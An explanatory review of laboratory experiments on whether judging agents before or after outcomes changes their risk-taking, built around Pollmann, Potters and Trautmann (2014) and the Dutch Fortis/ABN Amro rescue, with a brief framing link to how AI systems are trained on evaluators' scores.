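# Accountability before or after the outcome: experiments on risk-taking by agents and what they mean for AI decision-makers

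## What it means to hold an agent accountable before or after the outcome

Accountability means having to answer to someone for what one has done. It matters when one person takes risks with another's money or safety, because someone other than the decision-maker bears the result. That person can judge the decision before the result is known or wait until afterward. A few laboratory experiments test whether this timing changes how much risk the decision-maker takes. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice when they train a system on evaluators' scores, since the evaluators can score a decision or its result. The only direct evidence on timing comes from *Risk taking by agents* by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann (2014), a paper of about 2,000 words, and a few companion studies.

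Pollmann and colleagues open their paper with two cases, one of which is a bank rescue. On Friday 3 October 2008, a week after the Belgian-Dutch financial group Fortis had run into an acute crisis, the Dutch government bought the group's Dutch subsidiaries, including its part of the bank ABN Amro, for €16.8 billion. The prime minister and Finance Minister Wouter Bos handled the final negotiations, and taxpayers would carry any loss. Nobody could know that day what the bank would sell for in ten years' time or what a collapse of Fortis would have cost. In 2012, the Committee of Parliamentary Inquiry into the Financial System still could not say in its *Conclusions and recommendations* what a collapse would have cost.

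In economics, an agent is a person or AI system that makes a decision on behalf of someone else, called the principal, who bears the result. Bos was the agent and the taxpayers were the principal. He had no clear financial stake in how the purchase turned out, but he had to answer to parliament, the press and the electorate.

Agents and principals can also differ in their attitudes to risk. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, a risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two, and a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. An agent can therefore fail a principal by taking too little risk as well as by taking too much. A preference-following choice matches the principal's known preferences, and for some principals that will be the riskier option.

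### Four points in time

The earliest check on an agent is prior approval, which the agent must obtain before acting. It was missing in the Dutch case. *Final report 'Credit Lost II'*, from the House of Representatives of the Netherlands, summarises the inquiry's finding that the minister told parliament about nearly all the crisis measures only afterwards, and that the handling of Fortis and ABN Amro infringed parliament's authority over the budget. The decision itself comes next, in this case the purchase of 3 October.

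People can judge a decision after it is made but before they know its outcome, and that period can be long. DutchNews.nl's *Wouter Bos collects third award* (2008) reports that by December 2008 the parliamentary press, members of parliament and the viewers of a television programme had all voted Bos politician of the year. A later profile, DutchNews.nl's *The Bos years* (2010), attributed the honour to his "competence in adversity" during the bank rescues. The people who voted for him knew what he had done but not what it would cost.

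The last point at which an agent can be judged is after the outcome, and the rescue shows that an outcome can take years to become clear. In late 2023 the finance ministry expected a shortfall of almost €7 billion. The share price then tripled, and by August 2026 the money recouped plus the value of the remaining stake came to within a billion euros of the €21.7 billion that the state had put in, according to figures in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch state close to breaking even on ABN Amro bailout* (2026). A critic in 2023 could call the purchase an expensive mistake and a defender in 2026 could call it nearly free, though both would be judging the same decision, made on the same information. The final result is still unknown, because the state still owns part of the bank. In October 2026 it announced a sale that would reduce its stake from 20.7 to 10.5 percent, as Nieuws.nl's *Staat verlaagt belang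 in ABN AMRO naar 10,5 procent* (2026) reported.

Pollmann and colleagues use the term ex-ante accountability for judgement after the decision but before anyone knows the outcome, and ex-post accountability for judgement once the outcome is known. In the experiments, the agent makes a decision that nobody can block, and the principal judges it before a random draw settles the outcome. "Ex ante", Latin for "beforehand", here means before that draw. In law and regulation, it often refers to prior approval, where the agent cannot act until someone says yes.

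Timing could matter because an evaluator who judges a decision after the outcome knows how it turned out. People tend to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well than when it turns out badly, even if the outcome gives them no new information about the decision's quality. Psychologists call this outcome bias. An agent who expects to be judged this way may choose differently.

### Three distinctions that are easy to run together

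The timing of an evaluation is separate from what the evaluator judges. Process accountability requires the agent to explain or justify how it made the decision, while outcome accountability requires it to answer for the result, however it got there. Lefebvre and Vieider (2012), in *Reining in Excessive Risk Taking by Executives*, imposed process accountability by telling participants in the role of chief executives that they might have to justify their decision-making to their shareholders. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe a trade-off for managers, in which process accountability gives them more control over how employees decide but outcome accountability leaves more room for innovation.

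An evaluator can judge a decision before its outcome is known without considering the agent's reasons. People understandably equate early judgement with judgement of process, since an evaluator who does not know the result cannot hold it against anyone. In the 2014 experiment, however, principals who judged before the draw saw only how many points the agent had invested, and the two could not communicate. This was ex-ante accountability with little or no process accountability. Process accountability can also come after the outcome, when an evaluator who knows the result asks how the agent arrived at the decision.

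Another distinction is between regulation, which sets rules or requires permission before anyone has suffered harm, and liability, which makes someone pay once harm has occurred. This distinction doesn't necessarily match those between early and late judgement or between process and outcomes.

An earlier episode in the ABN Amro affair does not fit the columns. In September 2007 the Dutch central bank and the finance minister gave Fortis, Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander the official permission they needed to take over the bank together. This was regulation by prior approval. Within a year Fortis and Royal Bank of Scotland were in deep trouble. The officials who had given permission were then judged in a parliamentary inquiry instead of a lawsuit, and much of the criticism concerned their process. The committee of inquiry criticised the central bank for relying largely on foreign supervisors'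 information about the buyers' financial health, and it repeated an earlier finding that the ministry's test of financial stability had been minimal.

It is hard to tell whether the committee kept the outcome from influencing its view of the procedure. It noted the "severe negative consequences" of the permission and, in the next sentence, concluded that a different decision "could and should have been taken". But a bad result is sometimes evidence about the decision. The Dutch negotiators of October 2008 used a valuation range of €12 to €20 billion, which left out capital shortfalls of €4 to €5 billion in the ABN Amro subsidiaries. With those shortfalls included, the committee put the range at €8 to €16 billion, so the price of €16.8 billion was above it. The later bills for extra capital therefore reflected shortfalls that the negotiators could have known about at the time, and it was not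 simply unfair for an evaluator to take those bills into account.

### The investment task

Experimenters can remove this difficulty in the laboratory by letting chance alone determine the outcome, with odds that everyone knows. Pollmann and colleagues did so with a task from Gneezy and Potters's *An experiment on risk taking and evaluation periods* (1997). Gneezy and Potters designed the task to test whether investors who evaluate their returns more often become more risk averse, and found that they do.

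The investor, or an agent acting for the investor, receives 100 points and divides them between a safe asset and a risky one. Points in the safe asset keep their value. Each point in the risky asset becomes 3.5 points with probability 1/3 (a return of +250%) and is lost with probability 2/3 (a return of −100%). The risky asset's average, or expected, return is (1/3 × 250%) − (2/3 × 100%) ≈ 16.7%. The risky share, x, is the percentage of the 100 points that goes into the risky asset. The investor has 100 + 2.5x points after a win and 100 − x after a loss.

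| Risky share (x) | Points after a win (probability 1/3) | Points after a loss (probability 2/3) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 225 | 50 | 108.3 |
| 100 | 350 | 0 | 116.7 |

In the middle row, 50 points stay in the safe asset and the other 50 either grow to 175 or are lost. Each extra point invested raises the expected total by a sixth of a point and widens the gap between the winning and losing totals by 3.5 points. Caution therefore lowers the expected total, and someone who cared only about that total would invest everything.

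The risky asset fails two times out of three, even though investing in it raises the expected total. So if an agent invests any amount and faces the principal after the result is known, the principal will usually have just lost points.

### From a risky share to a coefficient of risk aversion

Economists often convert the risky share into a coefficient of risk aversion, which puts choices from tasks with different odds on a common scale. The conversion assumes that people maximise expected utility: they attach a value, or utility, to each possible total, weight it by its probability, and pick the option with the highest sum. It also assumes a particular shape of utility, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), under which the utility of c points is

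u(c) = c^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

with the logarithm of c taking its place when r is exactly 1. The coefficient r measures risk aversion. At r = 0 utility is simply the number of points and the person is risk neutral. Higher values mean more aversion, and negative values mean risk seeking. "Constant relative" means that someone with twice the endowment would still put the same percentage of it at risk.

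The investor picks x to maximise

(1/3) · u(100 + 2.5x) + (2/3) · u(100 − x)

At the best x, shifting a tiny further amount into the risky asset brings no gain. What the shift adds after a win, weighted by its probability, exactly balances what it takes away after a loss. Utility rises at the rate c^(−r) when c grows, so this first-order condition is

(1/3) · 2.5 · (100 + 2.5x)^(−r) = (2/3) · (100 − x)^(−r)

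It is a special case of the condition that Border, in *Investment and Risk Aversion*, gives for risky assets in general. Multiplying both sides by 3/2 and gathering the powers of r on one side gives

((100 + 2.5x) / (100 − x))^r = 1.25

and taking logarithms leaves

r = ln(1.25) / ln((100 + 2.5x) / (100 − x))

For x = 50, the fraction is 225/50 = 4.5, so r = 0.223 / 1.504, or about 0.15. For a person with that coefficient, investing half is worth as much as 104 points for certain, while investing everything is worth only about 96, less than investing nothing. Investing 25 gives an r of about 0.29, and investing 75 gives about 0.09. The coefficients that Pollmann and colleagues report for their average investments agree with this formula.

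The formula works only for shares strictly between 0 and 100. As x approaches zero, r grows without limit. Crosetto and Filippin (2013) point out in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* that a person who invests everything could be risk neutral or risk seeking, and the task does not distinguish between the two. They think this matters because about 20% of their own participants came out as risk neutral or risk seeking.

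The value of r also depends on what counts as the investor's wealth. Participants in the 2014 experiment received a fixed payment of 100 points on top of the 100 to invest, which the formula leaves out. Adding it to both totals changes the fraction for x = 50 to 325/150, so the same choice implies an r of about 0.29, nearly double the value without the payment. The plain risky share is safer for comparing groups who all face the same task, because r only converts that share to another scale and requires extra assumptions to do so.

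Loss aversion, a tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, is a deeper problem. Crosetto and Filippin argue that the endowment is a natural reference point in this task, because the investor can keep all of it by doing nothing, and anything less feels like a loss. Someone who hates losses but is otherwise relaxed about risk will invest little, and the formula will give a high r. This ambiguity affects any study of accountability, because an agent who invests less under scrutiny may have become more risk-averse in general or may just dread having to show a principal a loss.

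The task also may not closely resemble real investing, where a stake seldom either more than triples or disappears. Goossens (2025) describes a series of tests that failed to replicate the pattern behind the 1997 result in more realistic settings, a failure attributed to the task's "all-or-nothing" gamble.

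## How people take risks for others when they are not accountable

To learn whether accountability changes how much risk an agent takes, an experimenter has to compare accountable agents with a baseline of agents who answer to nobody. Accountability that makes agents more cautious helps their principals if unaccountable agents take more risk than the principals would like, but hurts them if unaccountable agents already take too little. Researchers have compared people's risky choices for themselves and for others for more than fifty years, and they still disagree about whether people take more risk for others, less, or the same amount.

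### Conflicting experiments

In several experiments, people took more risk for others than for themselves. In a study by Pollmann and colleagues, unaccountable agents invested more than people who invested for themselves. Chakravarty and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern among management students in India, as Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) recount in *I Choose For You*. The students worked through lists of choices between two options, and the row at which a student switched indicated how risk averse that student was. They did this for their own money and for money that would go to randomly drawn participants who made no decisions. They were less risk averse with other people's money, and some sought risk. Polman (2012) had separate groups choose for themselves or for someone else, and those choosing for others took more risk.

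Other experimenters found the reverse. Reynolds, Joseph and Sherwood (2009) had each participant choose between a risky and a safe option, first for themselves and then for a group of other people. Participants picked the risky option more often for themselves. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2010) used the investment task of Gneezy and Potters and found that people invested less of others' money than of their own. Pollmann and colleagues got the opposite result with the same task, so the choice of task can't fully explain why the findings differ.

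*Risk-taking on Behalf of Others* (Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, 2017) lists 20 earlier experiments. Eight found that people took less risk for others than for themselves, six found that they took more, and three found no difference. The remaining three found that people were less averse to losses, or to both losses and risk, when choosing for others.

Eriksen and colleagues then gave 190 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway three tasks, which they did both for themselves and for another person. Only one task involved real money. It offered six gambles, from a sure 100 kroner (about €14) to an even chance of 7 or 250 kroner. Another task was a hypothetical choice between a job at one's current income and a job with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. In the remaining task, the students said how much of an imaginary million-kroner lottery win they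 would invest, with equal chances of doubling the investment or losing half of it.

On average, the students chose nearly the same gamble for themselves (3.98 on a scale from 1 to 6) as for the other person (3.88). The hypothetical investments did not differ significantly either. The only clear difference was on the job question, where students were more cautious for others (2.16 on a four-point scale) than for themselves (2.37). Even so, they expected their fellow participants to take more risk with other people's money than with their own.

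Although the averages were similar, many students took a different amount of risk for the other person than for themselves. In the gamble with real money, 27% took less risk for the other person, 32% took more and 41% made the same choice. But a student who took more risk for the other person in one task was no more likely to do so in the next, and only 3% shifted in the same direction in all three tasks.

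That 3% is low partly because, in each hypothetical task, 63% of the students made the same choice for both people and so could not count as shifting the same way every time. But if the shifts in the three tasks were unrelated, about 2% of students would have shifted the same way every time by chance, based on the percentages for each task. So there is little sign that some people are generally bolder, or generally more careful, with other people's money. Eriksen and colleagues suggest that some students may have chosen more or less at random for others, since those choices did not affect their own pay.

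### What the averages depend on

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. To make them comparable, it expresses each difference in standard deviations, usually as Cohen's d or the closely related Hedges's g. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small.

*Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found an average effect of d = 0.10, meaning that people took very slightly more risk for others than for themselves. The effect depended heavily on the kind of decision. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports effects from −0.66 to −0.78 in high-stakes hypothetical scenarios, which are far larger than the average and have the opposite sign.

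*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for others and for themselves (g = 0.009). People took more risk for others in decisions about relationships (g = 0.55) and less in medical decisions (g = −0.27), and these effects roughly cancelled out. Financial decisions showed no difference on average. When people could only win money, they took slightly more risk for others (g = 0.16, just short of statistical significance), and when they could only lose it, they took less (g = −0.26). Gambles that could end in either a gain or a loss, which include investment tasks, showed no difference.

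*We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Pavel Atanasov's summary of another meta-analysis, which covered 28 effects from 18 studies. Atanasov found that people were somewhat more risk averse for others (d = 0.15), and that the difference appeared only where losses were possible (d = 0.33). His results fit poorly with what Batteux and colleagues found for financial gambles, though the two analyses drew on different sets of studies.

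Some of the disagreement may be noise. Batteux and colleagues found that the results of the financial studies varied no more than expected by chance. If the true difference is close to zero, small experiments will sometimes find more risk-taking and sometimes less, and a researcher who looks for a reason behind each result may be trying to explain chance variation.

Mayiwar studied risk-taking among people who decide for others as part of their work. The 1,337 participants in four experiments in Norway included financial advisers, local-government leaders and hospital leaders. They read about a pension investment, layoffs or a salary negotiation, chose for themselves or for a client or colleague, and rated their preference for the risky option from 1 to 9. The advisers' ratings did not differ significantly (3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for clients), but their yes-or-no choices were significantly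 more cautious for clients. In the other three experiments, the ratings differed by 0.05 points or less. These experiments were too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, but they should have detected one of 0.66.

### Feelings, losses and responsibility

One proposed explanation is an empathy gap, in which people feel less emotion about a risk when someone else will bear it. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to seek it when trying to escape a loss. If emotion drives both tendencies, an agent who feels less should be closer to risk neutral, taking more risk than the principal over gains and less over losses. Batteux and colleagues' results for financial decisions roughly fit this pattern.

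In *Third-party decision-making under risk as a function of prior gains and losses* (Losecaat Vermeer, Boksem and Sanfey, 2020), participants won or lost €1.20 and then decided whether to accept a gamble with even odds. They gambled more after losing than after winning, but this difference was smaller when they played for somebody else. However, these agents expected the person they played for to rate them, so they can't serve as a baseline for agents who are not accountable.

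Mayiwar asked participants about their feelings and found little support for an empathy gap. Only the local-government leaders reported being calmer when deciding for someone else, and only the financial advisers reported relying less on intuition. Neither group rated the risky option significantly differently for themselves than for someone else. However, the scenarios were hypothetical and participants were fairly calm throughout, so there may have been little emotion for an empathy gap to reduce.

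A related explanation is that people are less loss averse when they choose for others, so they should accept more gambles that might end in a loss. Eriksen and colleagues consider weaker loss aversion for others one of the few clear tendencies in the experiments they reviewed, including Polman's from 2012. The pooled evidence supports this explanation less. Batteux and colleagues found no difference between choices for oneself and for others in financial gambles with a possible loss, and Atanasov found more caution for others where losses were possible, the opposite of what weaker loss aversion would produce.

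Social responsibility would push agents toward caution, because they do not want to harm someone who depends on them. Eriksen and colleagues list five experiments in which people decided for their own group, and all five found less risk-taking. But caution lowers expected earnings in the Gneezy and Potters task, so it is responsible there only if the principal dislikes risk enough to accept the lower earnings.

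Social values theory avoids this problem by proposing that people choose for others whatever society approves of. Earlier work had found that people made riskier choices for others in situations where people admire risk-taking. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) examined physical safety, where most people approve of caution. The theory matches the contrast that Batteux and colleagues found between relationships and medicine. But they warn that the relevant social values are hard to identify in advance, which makes the theory easier to fit to results than to test.

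Wording may also matter. Some experimenters use neutral instructions, while others speak of "investment managers" and "clients". In the Stavanger job question, students said which job they would choose for themselves and which they would advise another person to take. This was the only task with a clear average difference, which either the subject of jobs or the switch from choosing to advising could have caused. Mayiwar described the same options as gains and as losses, and participants took more risk under the loss wording in all four experiments. The increase was about the same whether they were deciding for themselves or for others. This suggests that agents are not immune to framing, but it doesn't show whether words such as "client" change behaviour.

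### When the choice costs the agent something

In many experiments, choosing for someone else costs the agent nothing, so a selfish agent has no reason to think about the choice. Agranov and colleagues attached a price to these choices. They recruited 300 American adults online and analysed the answers of 267 after dropping those who made obviously careless choices. One in five participants received a bonus based on one of their decisions.

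Suppose a participant values a 50% chance of $18.50 for themselves the same as $9 for certain. The researchers doubled both amounts for another person and measured how much money the participant would give up to get that person $18 for certain, and how much to get them a 50% chance of $37. A participant who is equally risk averse for both people would give up the same amount in each case, while one who would give up more for the certain $18 is more cautious for the other person than for themselves.

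Agranov and colleagues also used the usual method, in which participants chose between a gamble and a sure amount for the other person at no cost to themselves. With 50% gambles, the two methods gave opposite answers:

| Attitude to risk for the other person | Choice costs the agent money | Choice costs the agent nothing |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious than for oneself | 45% | 27% |
| Equally cautious | 31% | 13% |
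| Less cautious | 24% | 60% |

The column for costly choices excludes the roughly 20% of participants who almost never gave up anything for the other person. This exclusion does not explain the contrast between the columns, because removing the same participants from the other column hardly changes that column's results.

Agranov and colleagues trust the costly choices more because these gave more stable results and better predicted the answers to a question the researchers had held back. The results from the costless choices were unstable, since the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else was no longer significant when the researchers used these choices to estimate risk aversion for the whole sample.

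But the costly method also has a weakness, because it mixes caution with generosity. Exley (2016), whose experiment Agranov and colleagues describe as the closest to theirs, found that people use risk as an excuse to give less to charity. Participants who would give up little money for another person's gamble may likewise have been looking for a reason to keep it. Cost also can't explain all the conflicts between earlier findings, since Reynolds and colleagues found that people were more cautious for others even when the choice cost them nothing.

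### Limited liability

An agent can also have money at stake by sharing in the principal's results. Füllbrunn and Luhan (2019), in *Responsibility and Limited Liability in Decision Making for Others*, compared several such arrangements in an investment task with the same odds as Gneezy and Potters's task. Participants acted as money managers and chose one investment, from a €9 endowment, for each of six clients. Managers and clients stayed anonymous to each other to keep accountability out of the experiment.

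| Whose money, and how the manager gains | Participants | Average invested (of €9) | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own money only | 140 | €4.53 | 50% |
| Clients' money, no share in the result | 140 | €3.87 | 43% |
| Clients' and manager's money, same result for all | 140 | €3.92 | 44% |
| Clients' money, manager gets 5% of gains and bears no losses | 105 | €6.85 | 76% |
| Clients' money, manager gets 50% of gains and bears no losses | 49 | €6.03 | 67% |

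Delegation alone made managers more cautious, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Putting their own €9 at risk alongside the clients' money made no further difference. The added caution came from managers who described themselves as relatively willing to take risks. They invested an average of €5.42 for themselves but €4.27 for clients, while the more cautious managers invested about €3.20 for both. The risk-tolerant managers also believed that others would invest less than they did, so they may have been trying to follow their clients' wishes.

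Managers took more risk with clients' money when they had limited liability. A manager who took 5% of each client's gains and bore none of the losses could expect to earn only €2.25 from investing everything, yet average investment was 77% higher than without the fee. These managers invested €1.57 more than they thought people would invest for themselves, while managers without a fee invested €0.58 less. In this experiment, the incentive increased risk-taking, but delegation alone did not. Stock options give executives a similarly one-sided stake.

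More risk was not necessarily bad for the clients. With the 5% fee, their expected earnings were €9.86, slightly above the €9.65 from managers with no fee. With the 50% fee, clients lost an expected 25 cents on each euro invested, and managers still invested two thirds of the money.

### Correction or distortion

Suppose that accountability lowered the risky share by seven percentage points in each of these settings. Managers with no fee would go from 43% to 36%, twice as far below the 50% that people chose for themselves. Managers with the 5% fee would go from 76% to 69%, closer to that figure. Accountability would reduce risk in both cases, but it would correct the managers' behaviour only for those with the fee. The agents of Pollmann and colleagues started above the level that people chose for themselves, and those of Eriksen and Kvaløy started below it, so a reduction in risk would not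 have the same value in both experiments.

People's average choice for themselves is also only a rough guide to what a particular principal wants. In Stavanger, the average gambles for self and other were almost identical, even though 59% of the students chose differently for the two. Accountability could lead some agents to take more risk and others less, bringing them closer to what their own principals want without changing the average. To detect this, an experimenter has to know each principal's preference and count how many choices follow it.

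## The direct test: rewards given before or after the outcome is known

To test whether the timing of rewards matters, Pollmann and colleagues gave 244 students in Tilburg, the Netherlands, the Gneezy and Potters investment task. They varied whose points were at stake and when, if ever, the owner of those points could reward the person who invested them. Each student took part in only one condition.

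### The four conditions

| Condition | Who owns the investment | When the principal can reward the agent | Number of decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWN | The investor | There is no principal | 44 |
| OTHER | The principal | Never | 33 |
| REWARD BEFORE | The principal | After seeing the investment, before the draw | 34 |
| REWARD AFTER | The principal | After seeing the investment and the draw | 33 |

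REWARD BEFORE is ex-ante accountability and REWARD AFTER is ex-post. In both, the principal knew exactly how much the agent had invested, so a principal in REWARD AFTER could reward a sensible decision that had ended in a loss.

Principals paid rewards out of their fixed payment of 100 points per round and kept the rest, so they could afford a reward even after losing the whole investment. Agents had no share in the investment, so their only financial reason to care about it was the reward. Each point was worth one cent, so the largest possible reward was one euro per round.

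The pairs stayed together for five rounds. Partners were anonymous to each other and could not communicate, so in the first round an agent could only guess which investment would please the principal. After that, agents could get some idea from the earlier rewards. Every round started with a new endowment, and nobody could reinvest earlier winnings.

### The first round

Pollmann and colleagues graph the average risky shares without printing the numbers, but they report the expected return in each condition. Dividing that return by the risky asset's expected return of 16.67% gives the average risky share.

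| Condition | Expected return | Risky share (calculated) | Coefficient of risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWN | 8.99% | 54% | 0.14 |
| OTHER | 11.66% | 70% | 0.10 |
| REWARD BEFORE | 8.33% | 50% | 0.15 |
| REWARD AFTER | 9.49% | 57% | 0.13 |

Unaccountable agents invested 16 points more than people did for themselves (OWN). Both kinds of accountability brought the average back to about the OWN level. Pollmann and colleagues can only speculate about why their result for unaccountable agents is the opposite of Eriksen and Kvaløy's. They suggest that the instructions may explain it. Eriksen and Kvaløy described the investor as a client whose money the agent had to manage, while Pollmann and colleagues told agents only, "Your task is to make an investment for another participant."

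These averages may not show how much students wanted to invest, because investments had to be between 0 and 100 points, and some students who invested all 100 might have invested more if allowed. Pollmann and colleagues therefore used a Tobit regression, which assumes that each person has a desired investment that can lie outside the limits, and estimates how the average desired investment differs between conditions. The table gives the differences from OTHER, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error indicates how much an estimate would vary by chance between samples, and an estimate is conventionally significant if its size is at least about twice its standard error.

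| Difference from OTHER | Round 1 | Round 5 | All five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWN | −25.3 (9.9) | −3.4 (14.4) | −17.2 (10.3) |
| REWARD AFTER | −20.0 (10.6) | −4.6 (15.4) | −17.4 (11.0) |
| REWARD BEFORE | −28.8 (10.4) | −31.7 (15.1) | −29.1 (14.4) |

The first-round estimates are about one and a half times the differences in students' actual investments because they refer to desired investments. For example, agents in REWARD BEFORE invested 20 points less than those in OTHER, while the estimated difference is 28.8 points.

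The first-round evidence for an effect of ex-ante accountability is good, but the evidence for ex-post accountability is weaker. The estimate for REWARD AFTER is 1.9 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about .06. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work, and the usual threshold for significance is .05. Pollmann and colleagues ran six versions of the regression, and the difference between REWARD AFTER and OTHER was not significant at the .05 level in any of them.

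They also found no significant difference between either reward condition and OWN in the first round (p = .72 for REWARD BEFORE and .58 for REWARD AFTER). That fits their conclusion that accountability reduced risk-taking to the level people choose for themselves. But with groups this small, the tests could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

In the first round, men's desired investments were about 31 points higher than women's, a larger effect than that of accountability. Controlling for gender shrinks the estimate for OWN from −25.3 to −19.5 and the estimate for REWARD BEFORE from −28.8 to −23.9. Both remain significant, but part of the original gaps came from the different mix of men and women in each group.

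### The fifth round

By the last round, investments in OWN, OTHER and REWARD AFTER were similar, with REWARD AFTER almost indistinguishable from OWN (p = .94). Investments in REWARD BEFORE were still low, and were now significantly below those in OWN as well (p = .04).

The gap in risk-taking between OTHER and REWARD BEFORE barely changed over the five rounds. Since REWARD BEFORE stayed low throughout, OTHER must have stayed fairly high. This suggests that the other two groups increased their risk-taking to the level of OTHER, not that unaccountable agents became more cautious. People investing for themselves ended up taking about as much risk as unaccountable agents did. If the choices people made for themselves are the benchmark, the agents in REWARD BEFORE went from taking about the right amount of risk to taking too little.

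The later rounds are harder to interpret than the first because agents had by then seen some gambles succeed and others fail, and those in the reward conditions had also seen what their principals paid. Even agents who started with the same investment could have had very different experiences by round five. The standard errors grew by about half, which Pollmann and colleagues attribute to such uncontrolled influences.

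It is also odd that accountability had its clearest effect in the last round. A principal who cared only about money would pay nothing in round five, because there was no later decision to influence. An agent who foresaw this would have had no financial reason to please the principal. Agents in REWARD BEFORE may therefore have stayed cautious out of habit, because they believed principals would be fair, or because they wanted approval.

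### Did the timing make a difference?

Pollmann and colleagues conclude that there are "important differences between the two types of accountability". Their evidence is that REWARD BEFORE differed significantly from OTHER and OWN in the fifth round, while REWARD AFTER differed significantly from neither. They do not report a test of REWARD BEFORE against REWARD AFTER, which the claim needs. One comparison can be significant and another not, even when the difference between the two reward conditions is well within the range of chance.

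The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. Each reward group was about the same size as OTHER, so the difference between the two reward groups should have about the same standard error as either group's difference from OTHER.

| | REWARD AFTER minus REWARD BEFORE | Approximate standard error | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8.8 | 10.5 | .40 |
| Round 5 | 27.2 | 15 | .07 |
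| All five rounds | 11.7 | 11 | .29 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The fifth-round difference comes close, but past luck and past rewards affected that round most. In the first round, before either could have an effect, there is little sign that timing mattered.

The experiment was too small for this result to show that timing is irrelevant. It had an 80% chance of detecting a first-round difference between the reward conditions only if the true difference was at least around 30 points in desired investment, or about 20 points in actual investment. That is as large as the whole first-round gap between REWARD BEFORE and OTHER.

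The regression for all five rounds also probably contains a misprint. The estimate for REWARD BEFORE has three stars, which denote significance at the 1% level, but with the printed standard error of 14.42 it should have only two. The other standard errors in that column are between 10 and 11, and a value in that range would be consistent with three stars, so the rough test above uses 11. The estimate is significant at the 5% level either way.

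Some later work overstates how cautious agents were under ex-ante accountability. In the first round, these agents put half of their principals' money into a gamble that fails two times out of three, yet *Fostering the Best Execution Regime* (Casal, Ploner and Sproten, 2014) describes their choices as "extremely cautious".

Anyone can now run the proper test, because the dataset that Pollmann and colleagues produced in 2011 has been freely available through Heidelberg University's data repository since 2016. Researchers have reanalysed it to study how the principals set rewards, but no one appears to have published a reanalysis of the agents' investments. No one appears to have published a direct replication either, although the article has 58 citations in Scopus.

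### Other experiments on timing

The closest thing to an independent test suggests the opposite. *The Foresighted Outcome Effect* (Lerer, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, compared the same two kinds of accountability but had principals impose fines. In the first study, 81 students each received 50 shekels (about $14.50), supposedly owned jointly with a partner. They could keep the money or take a gamble with even odds of ending up with 80 or 20 shekels. The two would split the result equally.

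| Condition | Students | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cannot impose a fine | 20 | 75% |
| Partner can impose a fine before knowing the outcome | 31 | 67.7% |
| Partner can impose a fine after learning the outcome | 30 | 43.3% |

A fine cost the student 10 shekels, so a student who gambled, lost and was fined would have nothing left from that round. The students did not know that their partners were fictitious and that a random procedure decided on the fines.

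Unlike Pollmann and colleagues, Lerer compared early and late judgement directly. The difference of 24 percentage points was just short of statistical significance (p = .058), but it became significant after adjusting for age, gender and field of study. In a second study, 44 coaches from a youth basketball club chose between options in coaching scenarios. They too were more cautious when they expected to be judged after the outcome.

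Lerer's explanation is that agents anticipate outcome bias. An agent who expects a principal to punish bad luck will try to avoid any chance of a bad result. *Foresighted outcome effect*, a journal article based on the thesis, contrasts this with standard principal-agent theory, which assumes principals draw adequate conclusions from noisy outcomes.

Another possible explanation is that agents choose the safe option so that the principal can't compare it with how the gamble would have gone. Lerer tested this with 111 participants by revealing the result of the gamble even when the agent had turned it down. Agents who expected late judgement were still more cautious, so a wish to hide the alternative cannot fully explain their caution.

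When Lerer replaced the fine with a reward, in a study with 83 participants, the extra caution under late judgement no longer appeared. This version is the most similar to the 2014 experiment, and its result is easier to reconcile with that experiment's findings. A fine gives agents a reason to avoid losses, but a reward also gives them something to gain from a win, so the direction of any timing effect may depend on whether principals punish or reward. This is still a guess, because an effect of the same size can appear in one small study and not in another by chance.

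The tasks differ in other ways too. The students in Lerer's experiment shared in the result, whereas the Tilburg agents did not. Caution also lowered the principal's expected earnings in Tilburg, but not the partner's in Lerer's experiment, where the gamble and the safe option had the same average payoff.

Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, studied whether late judgement can lead agents to make choices that are plainly worse. Agents chose between two lotteries on a principal's behalf, one of which was better by any ordinary standard. The worse lottery was nevertheless more likely to pay the higher amount on any given draw. A follow-up, which Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, set out before collecting the data, includes this pair:

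| State (each has probability 1/3) | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £19.98 | £1.09 |
| 2 | £10.76 | £19.53 |
| 3 | £1.54 | £10.31 |

The better lottery's highest, middle and lowest prizes are each 45 pence above those of the worse lottery, but the worse lottery pays more in two of the three states. If a principal sees both results and rewards the agent for choosing the lottery that paid more, the agent is more likely to be rewarded for choosing the worse lottery.

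In the 2024 experiment, many principals rewarded agents in this way, even though they could see exactly what the agent had chosen. Most agents foresaw this, but only the strategically sophisticated ones tended to pick the worse lottery when they believed they would earn more by doing so. Many agents therefore expected biased judgement but did not act on it, which is a problem for any theory in which late judgement changes decisions simply because agents expect it.

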